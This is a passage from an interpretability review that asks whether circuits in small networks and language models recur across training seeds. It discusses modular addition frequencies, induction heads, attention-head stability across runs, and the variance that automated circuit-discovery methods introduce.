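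This can only hold after removing symmetries, since the two orderings of our two-neuron network have identical mechanisms but a barrier of 2.125 between them. The converse does not follow, because two networks with no barrier between them can have different circuits, as the four-neuron example shows. The result also depends on using straight lines. Lubana and colleagues found simple curved paths of low loss between mechanistically dissimilar networks that no straight path of low loss connected, even after reordering. Networks with different mechanisms can therefore share a basin if basins may include curved paths.

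Their result matters for fine-tuning because a fine-tuned network often stays linearly connected to the network it came from. If the original relied on a misleading cue, such as the background, fine-tuning on clean data may leave that reliance in place. Lubana and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that breaks the linear connection to change the mechanism.

### Which frequencies survive in modular addition

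Loss barriers show whether two runs ended in different parts of the loss landscape, but not why. Modular addition is a good task for studying the causes because researchers already know the family of possible circuits. The randomly initialised embedding contains a little of every frequency, and only a few remain after training.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, measured how much of each frequency the embedding contains. If *E*ₙ is the vector for the number *n*, the signal of frequency *k* is

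‖Σₙ cos(2π*kn*/*p*) *E*ₙ‖² + ‖Σₙ sin(2π*kn*/*p*) *E*ₙ‖².

The initial signal of a frequency *k* is large if the embedding vectors contain a clear circle on which the numbers step round at that frequency. The network had a 128-dimensional embedding followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and usually kept three to five frequencies. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained from each one 50 times, drawing new starting weights for the other layers and a new set of training questions each time. Frequencies with stronger initial signals survived more often (correlation 0.85).

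That figure describes averages over many runs, and a single run is harder to predict. The same embedding led to different survivors depending on the rest of the network and the training questions, so the embedding only makes some survivors more likely than others.

Two interventions show that a frequency's initial strength affects whether it survives training. Ding and colleagues strengthened or weakened one frequency in the starting embedding and left the others unchanged. That frequency survived nearly every time when it was much stronger than average, and rarely when it was much weaker. They also built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost no signal at any other. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer the two were in strength. Sometimes, though, training revived a frequency that had started with almost no signal, which initial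 strength cannot explain.

Frequencies whose signal shrank least in the first four training steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both initial signal and early growth sorted survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy, but guessing that no frequency survives would do about as well or better. With *p* = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, that guess would be right for 83% to 90% of them. The interventions are much better evidence.

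The surviving frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network, the network failed at the task. Keeping two still gave a high loss, and keeping three brought the loss close to zero. The number of surviving frequencies grew with *p* and with the embedding width, and fell as weight decay became stronger.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds a similar competition between frequencies inside individual neurons. Before training, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are a mixture of waves at every frequency. For a given frequency, let *φ* be the shift of the incoming wave and *ψ* the shift of the outgoing one. The neuron contributes to the right answer when *ψ* = 2*φ*, and the wave grows fastest when *ψ* is close to 2*φ*. The paper proves that, in neurons that square their input and start with small weights,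 the frequency with the largest initial waves and the smallest gap between *ψ* and 2*φ* outgrows the rest exponentially. In the paper's 512-neuron network, every frequency came to dominate some neurons, so the starting weights decided which neuron carried which frequency but removed none from the network as a whole.

### What the training recipe decides

The seed does not decide everything that varies between circuits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* examined how many neurons take part in the addition circuit, and found that this number varied little between seeds but greatly between training methods. It measures the size of the circuit by an effective neuron count,

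(Σ *a*ⱼ)² / Σ *a*ⱼ²,

where *a*ⱼ is the size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights. If two neurons in a layer of four have outgoing weights of size 3 and the other two have none, the count is 6²/18 = 2.

Networks trained with the Adam optimiser had an effective neuron count of about 154 out of 256 in their first hidden layer. Ordinary training sends larger corrections to some neurons than others, and those that receive little shrink under weight decay until they have little effect. Rescaling the corrections so that every neuron received the same amount raised the count to about 254. The networks still added by the same periodic method, although average accuracy on unseen questions fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

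The imbalance develops during training. When the network had just memorised its training questions, the circuit used nearly all the neurons evenly, and it narrowed during the delay before the network generalised. Circuits spread over more neurons tolerated random deletions better, while concentrated ones adapted about twice as fast when the task changed from addition to subtraction, largely by recruiting idle neurons.

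A researcher who measured circuit size in one network could therefore expect a similar size from another seed, but not from another optimiser. The frequencies, however, will probably differ between seeds.

### Three induction circuits in one transformer

An induction circuit has two attention heads, one that records the previous token and one that reads the record. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, these heads can sit in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies how the starting weights determine which pair forms the circuit.

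They first proved that, under certain assumptions about the task and the network's design, a few interpretable strengths can describe training in place of all the weights. Two of these are *β*, how strongly the head in layer 2 looks for records written by layer 1, and *β″*, how strongly layer 3 looks for records written by layer 2. They drew starting values for *β* and *β″* at random between 0 and 0.6, set all the other strengths to zero, and trained several thousand networks. To identify the dominant circuit in each network, they kept one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest loss.

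| Winning circuit | Starting strengths that favour it | Are these part of the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | Large *β* and large *β″* | Only *β* |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Larger *β* | No |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Large *β″* | Yes |

The initial strength of a circuit's own parts predicts when the circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins, but not when either of the other two does. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits help and hinder one another. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to write records, whereas the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to read them. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 can cooperate, because both use layer 1 to record the previous token. A large *β″* may help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening a rival of the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The boundaries in the results fit this account. They were sharp between the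 circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others, and gradual between the two that share layer 1.

Two initial numbers decide which circuit wins here partly because of how the experiment was set up. Everything else started at zero, and after each training step the researchers projected the weights back onto seven directions, which together make up the three circuits. The networks also had no ordinary neurons or normalisation. In a normal transformer, thousands of other starting weights could affect the outcome. Still, the experiment shows that which circuit wins can depend on the starting strength of parts that circuit does not use, so a researcher who looked only at the winning circuit's own starting weights could miss the cause.

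The training data also influence which circuit forms. In a two-layer version, the network could either use an induction circuit or memorise which token usually follows which. Musat and colleagues prove that once the memorised answers are in place, the push towards an induction circuit shrinks to about

*f*ᵣ + (1 − *f*ᵣ)*f*ᵥ

of its original strength, where *f*ᵣ is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network cannot memorise, and *f*ᵥ is the share of the remaining questions where the usual answer is wrong. If these are 20% and 10%, the push falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. The result assumes a very large vocabulary and thorough memorisation. Repeating the relevant pair in the text has the opposite effect and strengthens the push roughly in proportion to the number of repeats.

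### Combining two runs

The experiments so far changed the starting weights. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, intervened partway through training. This single-author preprint covers only one-layer transformers trained on addition and multiplication with *p* = 59.

Truong trained 32 networks per task from different seeds and summarised each final circuit by its spectrum, the share of each frequency in the embedding. For multiplication, this required relabelling the numbers so that multiplying becomes adding. No two networks had spectra with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, so Truong counts 32 distinct circuits for each task. The mean similarity was 0.18 to 0.20, close to the 5/29 = 0.17 expected by chance if each network used five of the 29 frequencies at random, with equal weight. Every pair had a positive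 similarity, and Truong leaves open whether this reflects something shared, but spectra contain no negative values, so their similarity cannot fall below zero.

For the main experiment, Truong formed ten pairs of networks, A and B, for each task, with no seed in more than one pair, and stopped training each network before it grokked. A network's weights form a vector *θ* with length (or norm) *r* and direction *u*, so that *θ* = *r* × *u*. A chimera combines the norm of one network with the direction of the other. Truong continued training each chimera, then subtracted its similarity to A's final circuit from its similarity to B's, so a negative score means the chimera ended up more like A and a positive score means more like B.

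| Weights at the start of continued training | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| A's direction, average of the two norms | −0.707 | −0.736 |
| B's direction, A's norm | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| A random direction, as far from A's as B's is | −0.031 | −0.051 |

The final circuit matched that of the network that supplied the direction in all 40 chimeras, though these came in twos from 20 pairs of networks and so are not 40 independent cases. The result also held when Truong kept either network's optimiser history instead of starting afresh, except for one pair in one condition. The norm had a weaker effect, moving the time of grokking about 30% of the way towards that of the network that supplied the norm.

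The result is less surprising than the word "chimera" suggests, because a chimera with B's direction and A's norm is B's network with every weight multiplied by *r*(A)/*r*(B). The experiment therefore shows that a network's frequencies are largely settled before it groks and that rescaling all its weights does not undo them, but not that a piece of one network can impose its circuit on another. Truong also swapped individual groups of layers and found that several pulled the circuit towards the donor, but tested only three pairs per task and calls that result suggestive.

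In a more informative experiment, Truong moved the direction gradually from A's to B's while keeping A's norm. The final circuit stayed like A's, then switched abruptly to resemble B's. With the path divided into four equal steps, 82% to 88% of the change on average fell within one step. The switch came between 0.24 and 0.44 of the way to B when A had a high norm, meaning it was still far from grokking, and between 0.64 and 0.89 when A had a low norm.

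Truong concludes that the norm of the receiving network determines how easily another circuit can replace its own. The two groups of pairs did not overlap on either task, but the smaller group must have contained only two pairs for addition and three for multiplication. The reported probabilities, 0.022 and 0.0083, are 1/45 and 1/120 rounded, which are the chances of picking a particular two or three pairs from ten.

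The norm may also be a proxy for how well developed the two networks' frequencies are relative to each other. Truong chose pairs with large differences in norm, so a receiving network with a high norm would usually have a partner with a low one, closer to grokking and with better-developed frequencies. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of A's weakness from that of B's strength. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture of the two directions contains both networks' frequencies, and that those with the stronger signal tend to survive. The switch would then come early when B's frequencies are more developed than A's and late when they are less developed, whatever the norms. Rescaling A's weights before repeating the experiment would test this, because it changes the norm but not the relative strength of the frequencies.

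## Do language models trained from different seeds form the same circuits?

Truong could measure how much two addition circuits had in common because researchers know which frequencies such a circuit can use. Nobody has a comparable list of possible components for language models, so researchers compare the parts they can recognise, mostly attention heads. Three of the kinds of correspondence Trott lists help sort these comparisons: function, position and timing in training. Trott considers only function strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, but it is the hardest of the three to test, and most of the evidence concerns position and timing.

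### When do the same heads appear?

Trott tested timing and position on a very simple kind of head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one. He calls this 1-back attention. He used the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of text and released with copies saved during training. Trott examined 36 models at 16 points in training, covering the nine available seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters).

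If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention that a head gives from token *i* to token *j*, its 1-back score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1).

A head that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the previous token in a four-token sentence scores their average, 0.8. Trott ran every model on ten English stories and recorded the highest score among its heads at each point in training.

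In all four sizes, this score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, or less than 1% of training. The curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

This agreement is impressive, but the test is easy to pass. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, and even models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95. Pythia also has no saved copies between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so two seeds could differ in timing by almost a factor of two without the curves showing it.

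The position of 1-back heads varied more across seeds than their timing. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. The position results also changed when Trott instead compared each head's 1-back attention with its attention to the current token, but the timing results did not. If a paper studied a single Pythia model and reported a 1-back head forming in layer 3 at around step 1,000, the timing would probably hold in other seeds, but the head could form one layer away.

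Trott chose 1-back heads because they are useful for predicting almost any text, so other circuits may be less consistent across seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched for heads more closely tied to meaning, which attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its sense, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In the main 14-million-parameter Pythia model, two heads in layer 3 began to do this between steps 1,000 and 2,000, at about the time the model became better at separating the senses. They reproduced the timing analysis across the model's other seeds, but note that heads specialise differently from seed to seed.

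More complicated heads also appear at similar times in models of different sizes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text, appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that all the models learn common tasks first because they see the same data. If so, changing the seed should have little effect on the timing but changing the dataset might, so papers that report when a circuit forms should also describe the training data.

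### Matching every head with its closest counterpart

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Since they compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, a different neuron order cannot explain the low figure. A published claim about a particular neuron is therefore unlikely to hold in another training run unless someone has shown that the neuron is one of these few.

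Bali and colleagues did something similar for attention heads, with far more networks. They trained 1,210 GPT-style language models of 26 designs. Twenty-four of the designs covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, the presence or absence of blocks of ordinary neurons, and two optimisers. The other two were GPT-2 Small with each optimiser. They trained each smaller design from 50 seeds and each GPT-2 design from five.

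They scored each head in one reference network as follows:

1. Run a prompt through the reference network and another network of the same design. Write out each head's attention weights as a list, and compute the cosine similarity between the head's list and the list of every head in the same layer of the other network.
2. Average each of these similarities over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match.
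4. Repeat this for all the other networks of that design, and average the results.

Researchers can compare attention weights across networks without aligning coordinates, because the weights refer to tokens, which are the same in every network. Since the numbering of heads is arbitrary, they compare each head with its best match in the other network.

In the eight-layer design with eight heads per layer, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The eight-layer and twelve-layer designs generally had their lowest scores near the middle, and the gap between the best and worst layers was wider in deeper networks. Allowing a head to match any head in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the dip in the middle is not mainly due to heads moving up or down a layer. Most best matches still came from the same layer,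 though middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

### What does a score of 0.70 mean?

Some of the similarity between heads comes from the way attention works, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so any two heads agree there. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, they also agree on the second token but on nothing after it. Their similarity on a prompt of *n* tokens is therefore 2/*n*, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may be because the first few tokens count for less in longer prompts.

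The score also rises when the heads within a layer resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads were much alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle layers. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will closely match a head in any network that has that pattern at least once. Several heads can also share a best match, because the method does not pair heads one to one. The high score in the first layer therefore doesn't show that two networks contain the same set of first-layer heads. A fairer score would subtract a head's similarity to the average head in the other network's layer.

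The result for the middle layers still matters for reading circuit papers, because researchers usually single out a head for doing something unusual, and unusual heads least resemble their closest counterparts in other training runs.

Bali and colleagues suggest that the most important heads may be the hardest to replicate. They removed heads one at a time from the reference network and, within each layer, correlated the damage from removing each head with that head's stability. The correlations became more negative in later layers, so less stable heads there tended to matter more. But the correlations were small and noisy, and each rested on at most 16 heads, so they support the claim only weakly.

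### Weight decay and the residual stream

The optimiser affected how well heads matched across seeds. Bali and colleagues trained each design with both Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the other updates. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the eight-layer and twelve-layer models with neuron blocks and in all the models without them, but it made little difference in shallow models with neuron blocks. Performance on unseen text was almost the same with either optimiser, so readers could not use it to tell how a model was trained. A paper that reports a circuit from one model therefore needs to give the training recipe before others can judge how likely the circuit is to recur.

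The reason for the improvement is less clear. Layers with larger query weights (the matrix W_Q) tended to have less stable heads, and Bali and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled weight growth causes some of the instability. The correlation between weight size and stability across layers was negative in 25 of the 26 designs, but eight of those designs have only two layers, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1. Among the eight-layer designs it ranged from −0.03 to −0.84.

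The optimiser change provides better evidence than these correlations, but it may have raised the score for another reason. Smaller query weights produce smaller differences between attention scores, so a head spreads its attention more evenly. Two heads that spread their attention evenly will look alike even if they do different things with the information. If AdamW also made heads within one network more similar to each other, part of the gain would reflect more even attention rather than more reproducible functions.

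Bali and colleagues also used CKA to compare the residual stream between runs, and found it consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This would make sense if different sets of heads add up to much the same information. But the stream was scored with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and the two measures have no common scale. The stream at each layer also contains everything earlier layers wrote, so two streams can remain similar through the middle of the network even if the middle layers add different things.

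A claim that a model's residual stream contains some information by layer 6 is probably safer to generalise across seeds than a claim that a particular head put it there. Schiffman likewise compares algorithmic cores rather than individual heads in six language models.

### What attention patterns leave out

All these comparisons show which tokens a head reads from, but not what it copies from them or how that changes the output. Both depend on the matrices W_V and W_O, which do not affect the attention weights.

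In the indirect object identification task, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuits that Tigges and colleagues describe, name-mover heads attend to a name and make the model more likely to output it, while copy suppression heads attend to earlier names and make the model less likely to output them. The two kinds of head could therefore have similar attention patterns but opposite effects, and a score based on attention alone might count one as the other's counterpart.

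Attention patterns can also agree on one set of prompts and differ on another. On sentences with phrases such as "marinated lamb", the two layer-3 heads that Rivière and Trott found both looked like heads that attend to whichever word settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun. One of them gave 76% of its attention to the word before the noun. When they inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mainly to "of", so it was largely a 1-back head, one that attends to the previous word. The other head kept attending to the describing word.

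Rivière and Trott also set the two heads' query and key weights to zero, which reduced the model's ability to separate word senses more than doing the same to two other heads in the layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling selected heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, possibly because several heads there do overlapping work. If other seeds of that model have similar redundancy, a researcher who finds that one head is unimportant in one run learns little about whether the network needs that head's function.

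### One skill in six runs

Ablation can show which heads a network depends on. In the preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) applied it to a 51-million-parameter transformer, with eight layers of 16 heads, trained from six seeds. The training text consisted of short children's stories. In some examples, a sentence near the start gave a secret code, one of 512 codewords, and a later question asked for it.

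To find the heads responsible, Xu collected each head's output at the question for 2,000 examples and measured how many directions the outputs varied along. If *p*ᵢ is direction *i*'s share of the total, the measure is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

It is 1 when the outputs all lie along one direction, and 4 when they spread evenly over four. In the run from seed 42, four heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 while the network was learning the task, which suggests that their output had begun to depend on the codeword. The same method picked out a different set of heads in each of the other runs:

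| Seed | Heads in layer 1 | Heads in layer 6 | Heads in layer 7 | Heads in layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 271 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 149 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 123 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 314 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

(Xu numbers the layers from 0, so the first column of heads is layer 0 in the paper.)

For seed 42, the ablations are good evidence that the circuit is in the four first-layer heads. Removing all four cut accuracy on the puzzles from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing any one of them lowered it much less. Removing four other first-layer heads left accuracy unchanged, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered it only to 0.83. The four heads gave the original codeword 42 to 95 times as much attention as they gave an average unrelated token.

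The evidence from seed 271 is less clear. Removing its own four late heads cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, but removing the four first-layer heads that share seed 42's head numbers cut it to 0.25. The result shows only that seed 271 needs something in its first layer. It doesn't support Xu's conclusion that both runs use the same first-layer heads, because head numbers are arbitrary.

Removing four other first-layer heads in seed 271 would show whether these four are special. They may not be, because the first layer can matter for almost everything. In seed 42, removing all 16 first-layer heads more than doubled the loss on ordinary text. According to Xu's summary of the cross-seed tests, heads from one seed have no effect in another, but the results for seed 271 contradict this. The heads that Xu's method picks out clearly vary in location across seeds, but the location of the whole circuit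 may vary less.

The two runs also differed in accuracy on harder puzzles, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, where seed 271 reached 0.66 and seed 42 reached 0.33. One possible explanation is that a first-layer head receives each token before any other layer has added context, so it may find the answer by attending to any codeword, which would work poorly when there are distractions. This is speculative, and two runs can't establish it.

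A researcher who had studied only seed 42 would have reported, with good ablation evidence, that the network retrieves the code in its first layer. The most active heads were elsewhere in the other five seeds. Ablating a circuit in one network shows that the network depends on it, but not how often the circuit forms in the same place in other runs.

### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

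Individual heads also change roles within a single run. Tigges and colleagues tracked the heads that Pythia-160M used for simple tasks, and found that one name-mover head acquired its role about 4 billion tokens into training and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences (such as "11" followed by "12") lost its role while a head six layers later took over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

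To see whether the algorithm had changed too, they worked out the circuit for indirect object identification at the end of training. It has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover and copy suppression heads then raise the right name and lower the wrong one.

Researchers measured how much of the model's performance each step of the circuit explained at earlier points in training, by replacing the activations along the relevant connections. The figures were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. None changed dramatically once the circuit had formed. The same steps appeared in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160M model lacked one type of attention head that the others used to detect repetition.

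These results compare models of different sizes and at different points in training, not different seeds, so they are only indirect evidence that circuits generalise across runs. The measurements also look for the steps of the final circuit, so they could miss a step that the model used earlier and then dropped. Some of the change in which heads belong to the circuit may be noise from the automated search, which other researchers have measured on a single model. Still, if the heads in a circuit can change within one run, there is little reason to expect them to match the heads from another seed. The order of the steps is more likely to carry over, at least for simple tasks like these. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

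### Runs that agree on timing but not on the rule

*Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) describes a case in which even the rule a network learns seems to vary. The training documents are written in an artificial language and consist of short statements that assign values. A document might state three times that Anna is in room 12, later state once that she is in room 40, and then end with the question of where she is. The correct answer is the most recent value. But in every training document the old value appears several times and the new one only once, so a network that always picked the rarest value would also be right every time and have the same training loss.

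Liao and Liang trained 26-million-parameter transformers under 25 conditions, combining five levels of repetition with five ranges of distance between the last update and the question, with three seeds per condition. All 75 networks reached an accuracy of at least 0.999. To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited the test documents so that the old value, room 12, appeared once and the correct value, room 40, appeared three times and was still the latest. They scored each network by how often this edit raised the odds of the old value relative to the correct one. A score near 1 suggests that the network favours rare values, and a score near 0 that it favours repeated ones.

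In 13 of the 25 conditions, the scores of the three seeds differed by more than 0.3. In the most extreme condition, they were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98. With 400 test documents per network, the standard error of a score was at most 0.025, so a researcher with only one of these networks could have confidently reported either conclusion, depending on the seed.

The timing was much more consistent. Many of the networks first learned a shortcut, copying whichever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document, and only later learned to look up the person in question. The fastest drop in training loss marks this change, and the table shows when it occurred, averaged over the five distances.

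| Copies of the old value | Step of the change, by seed | Average score across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500, 6,100 and 4,220 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1,740, 2,660 and 1,960 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 740, 1,180 and 820 | 0.86 |

The times at which a mechanism appeared do not overlap across the three levels of repetition. Liao and Liang conclude that the data determined when a mechanism appeared but not which one. But the average score rose with repetition, up to 12 copies, so the data also had some influence on which mechanism appeared.

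These results don't establish that the 75 networks run two different algorithms, because the score records the direction of the change but not its size. The edit changed the odds in a typical document by only 7 to 11% in one condition with three copies, but multiplied them by 4 to 10 in one with 16 copies. A network that relied almost entirely on recency could score near 0 or near 1 because of a slight sensitivity to repetition. Liao and Liang also tested the networks by editing the input and did not compare their attention heads, so two networks with different scores may still share most of a circuit.

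The score also changed within a single run. One network reached an accuracy of 1.000 by step 5,000, but its score jumped from 0.34 at step 10,000 to 0.86 by step 12,000, and the loss did not reflect this change. Doubling the length of training with the same seed moved some scores by up to 0.55. In 32 of the 75 runs, testing before the lookup mechanism had formed gave a strong result in the wrong direction.

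This seems to conflict with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, but the two results may be compatible. Ordinary text probably contains many examples that penalise a model for copying the wrong name, whereas Liao and Liang designed their documents so that nothing penalised the wrong rule. For any circuit published from one model, a useful check is whether the training data contained cases where the proposed rule and its plausible rivals give different answers. Such cases favour the same rule in other seeds. Without them, the rule found in one network may be specific to that run, however clear the evidence for it is.

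## How much of the variation comes from the method of analysis?

Liao and Liang tested each network on enough documents to show that the gaps between seeds did not come from the choice of test documents. Few comparisons of circuits include such a check. Circuit-finding methods depend on a sample of prompts, cut-offs and sometimes their own random seed, so part of any difference between two networks may come from the analysis.

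### Splitting the variance

Suppose researchers train several networks, analyse each one several times, and record a number each time, such as how many attention heads the circuit contains. The variance of these numbers (their average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between runs + average variance of the analysis within a run

The first part is the variance of the networks' averages. Suppose four analyses of network A find 10, 14, 10 and 14 heads, and four analyses of network B find 12, 16, 12 and 16. The results for each network have a variance of 4. The two averages, 12 and 14, have a variance of 1. The total variance is therefore 5, and differences between analyses of the same network account for 80% of it. A researcher who analysed each network once could easily find 14 heads in A and 12 in B, and wrongly conclude that A has the larger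 circuit.

Most comparisons of circuits use overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Suppose repeated analyses of one network give circuits that overlap by 0.70 on average, and analyses of different networks give circuits that overlap by 0.65. If each circuit has 100 connections, two circuits from the same network differ on about 35 connections, and two from different networks differ on about 42. Repeated analysis of a single network would therefore produce about 83% of the disagreement seen between networks. We can attribute at most the remaining 7 or so connections to training.

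If an analysis includes a connection with probability *p*, two independent analyses disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of whether the connection is included.

Even the remaining 17% is uncertain. A gap of 0.05 could be sampling error if it was measured on only a few pairs of networks. Comparing two networks also requires matching their heads first, and a poor match lowers the overlap between networks but not within one. The figure of 0.70 depends on what the researcher varied. Running a deterministic method twice on the same prompts gives an overlap of 1.00, which doesn't reflect how much the result would change with different prompts.

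### How automated methods choose connections

Automated circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons. An edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The graph for Pythia-160M has 11,467 edges. The researcher supplies pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task.

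A method called ACDC goes through the edges one at a time. It replaces the activation sent along an edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

Testing every edge in this way is slow, so other methods estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that activation. Suppose the output is the square of an activation that is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The output falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The gradient at 3 is 6 and the activation changes by −2, so EAP estimates −12. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example the average gradient is 4, which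 gives the correct −8. The researcher then averages each edge's score over all the prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

The resulting circuit depends on the prompts, the type of corruption, the scoring formula, the way of averaging and the cut-off.

### What happens when researchers analyse one network many times?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of these choices on three fixed models: GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

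On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. In the estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. Variation between prompts need not make a circuit unstable, since averaging over 100 prompts cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to a tenth. The cut-off for including edges in the circuit probably amplifies the variation, because borderline edges can fall on either side.

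Méloux and colleagues then repeated the procedure on varied sets of prompts. Across models and tasks, circuits from 100 resamplings of one dataset overlapped by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing figure leaves out the verb task. The gap between resampled and new datasets is surprising, because two resampled datasets should vary about as much as two new ones of the same size. Differences in dataset size may explain some of it.

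Changing the settings had a larger effect. In the Llama model tuned to follow instructions, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the date task. The circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), although they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the indirect object task, a circuit of six edges and one of nine shared a single edge. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explains much of its behaviour. These results are therefore more useful as evidence against relying on default settings than as an estimate of the noise in a careful analysis.

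*Demystifying Variance* is a useful complement, because it asks which of these changes are noise at all. The paper, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separates three kinds of variation in EAP-IG:

- **Resampling variance** is the change in the circuit when the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. The paper treats this as a flaw and proposes a modified method, CEAP, that reduces it.
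- **Rephrasing variance** is the change when the researcher rewrites the prompts. The paper attributes this to the model, and argues that different templates activate different circuits.
- **Sample-wise variance** is the scatter in how well one circuit reproduces the model on individual prompts. The paper considers this mostly harmless, because the worst scores often come from how researchers define the measure.

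If the paper is right about rephrasing, no single circuit covers all the ways of posing a task. Comparisons between training runs should then use the same prompt templates for every network, or differences between templates will look like differences between runs.

### Can a procedure guarantee a stable circuit?

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to this instability with a procedure that works with any discovery method. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability *p*, runs the discovery method on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share *τ* of the repeats include it, and stays out if more than *τ* exclude it. Otherwise it gets no verdict. At a chosen confidence level, the verdicts provably stay the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most *r* additions, deletions or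 substitutions, where

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

With *τ* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, the formula gives 4.85, so the guarantee covers four changes. Since *τ* must be below 1, covering five changes requires deleting more than 87% of the examples in each repeat. The procedure therefore needs a dataset large enough for the discovery method to work on a small fraction of it.

In tests on image networks and GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary ones. These figures are the best cases, but they suggest that many unstable components contribute little.

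The guarantee covers small changes to the data for one network and one discovery method. It does not cover paraphrasing every prompt or retraining the network. Certification can reduce the variance from analysis, but it gives no information about the variance from training. A stable circuit can also be wrong, because if a scoring method makes the same error about an edge on every subsample, the procedure will certify that error.

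### Different circuits, same computation

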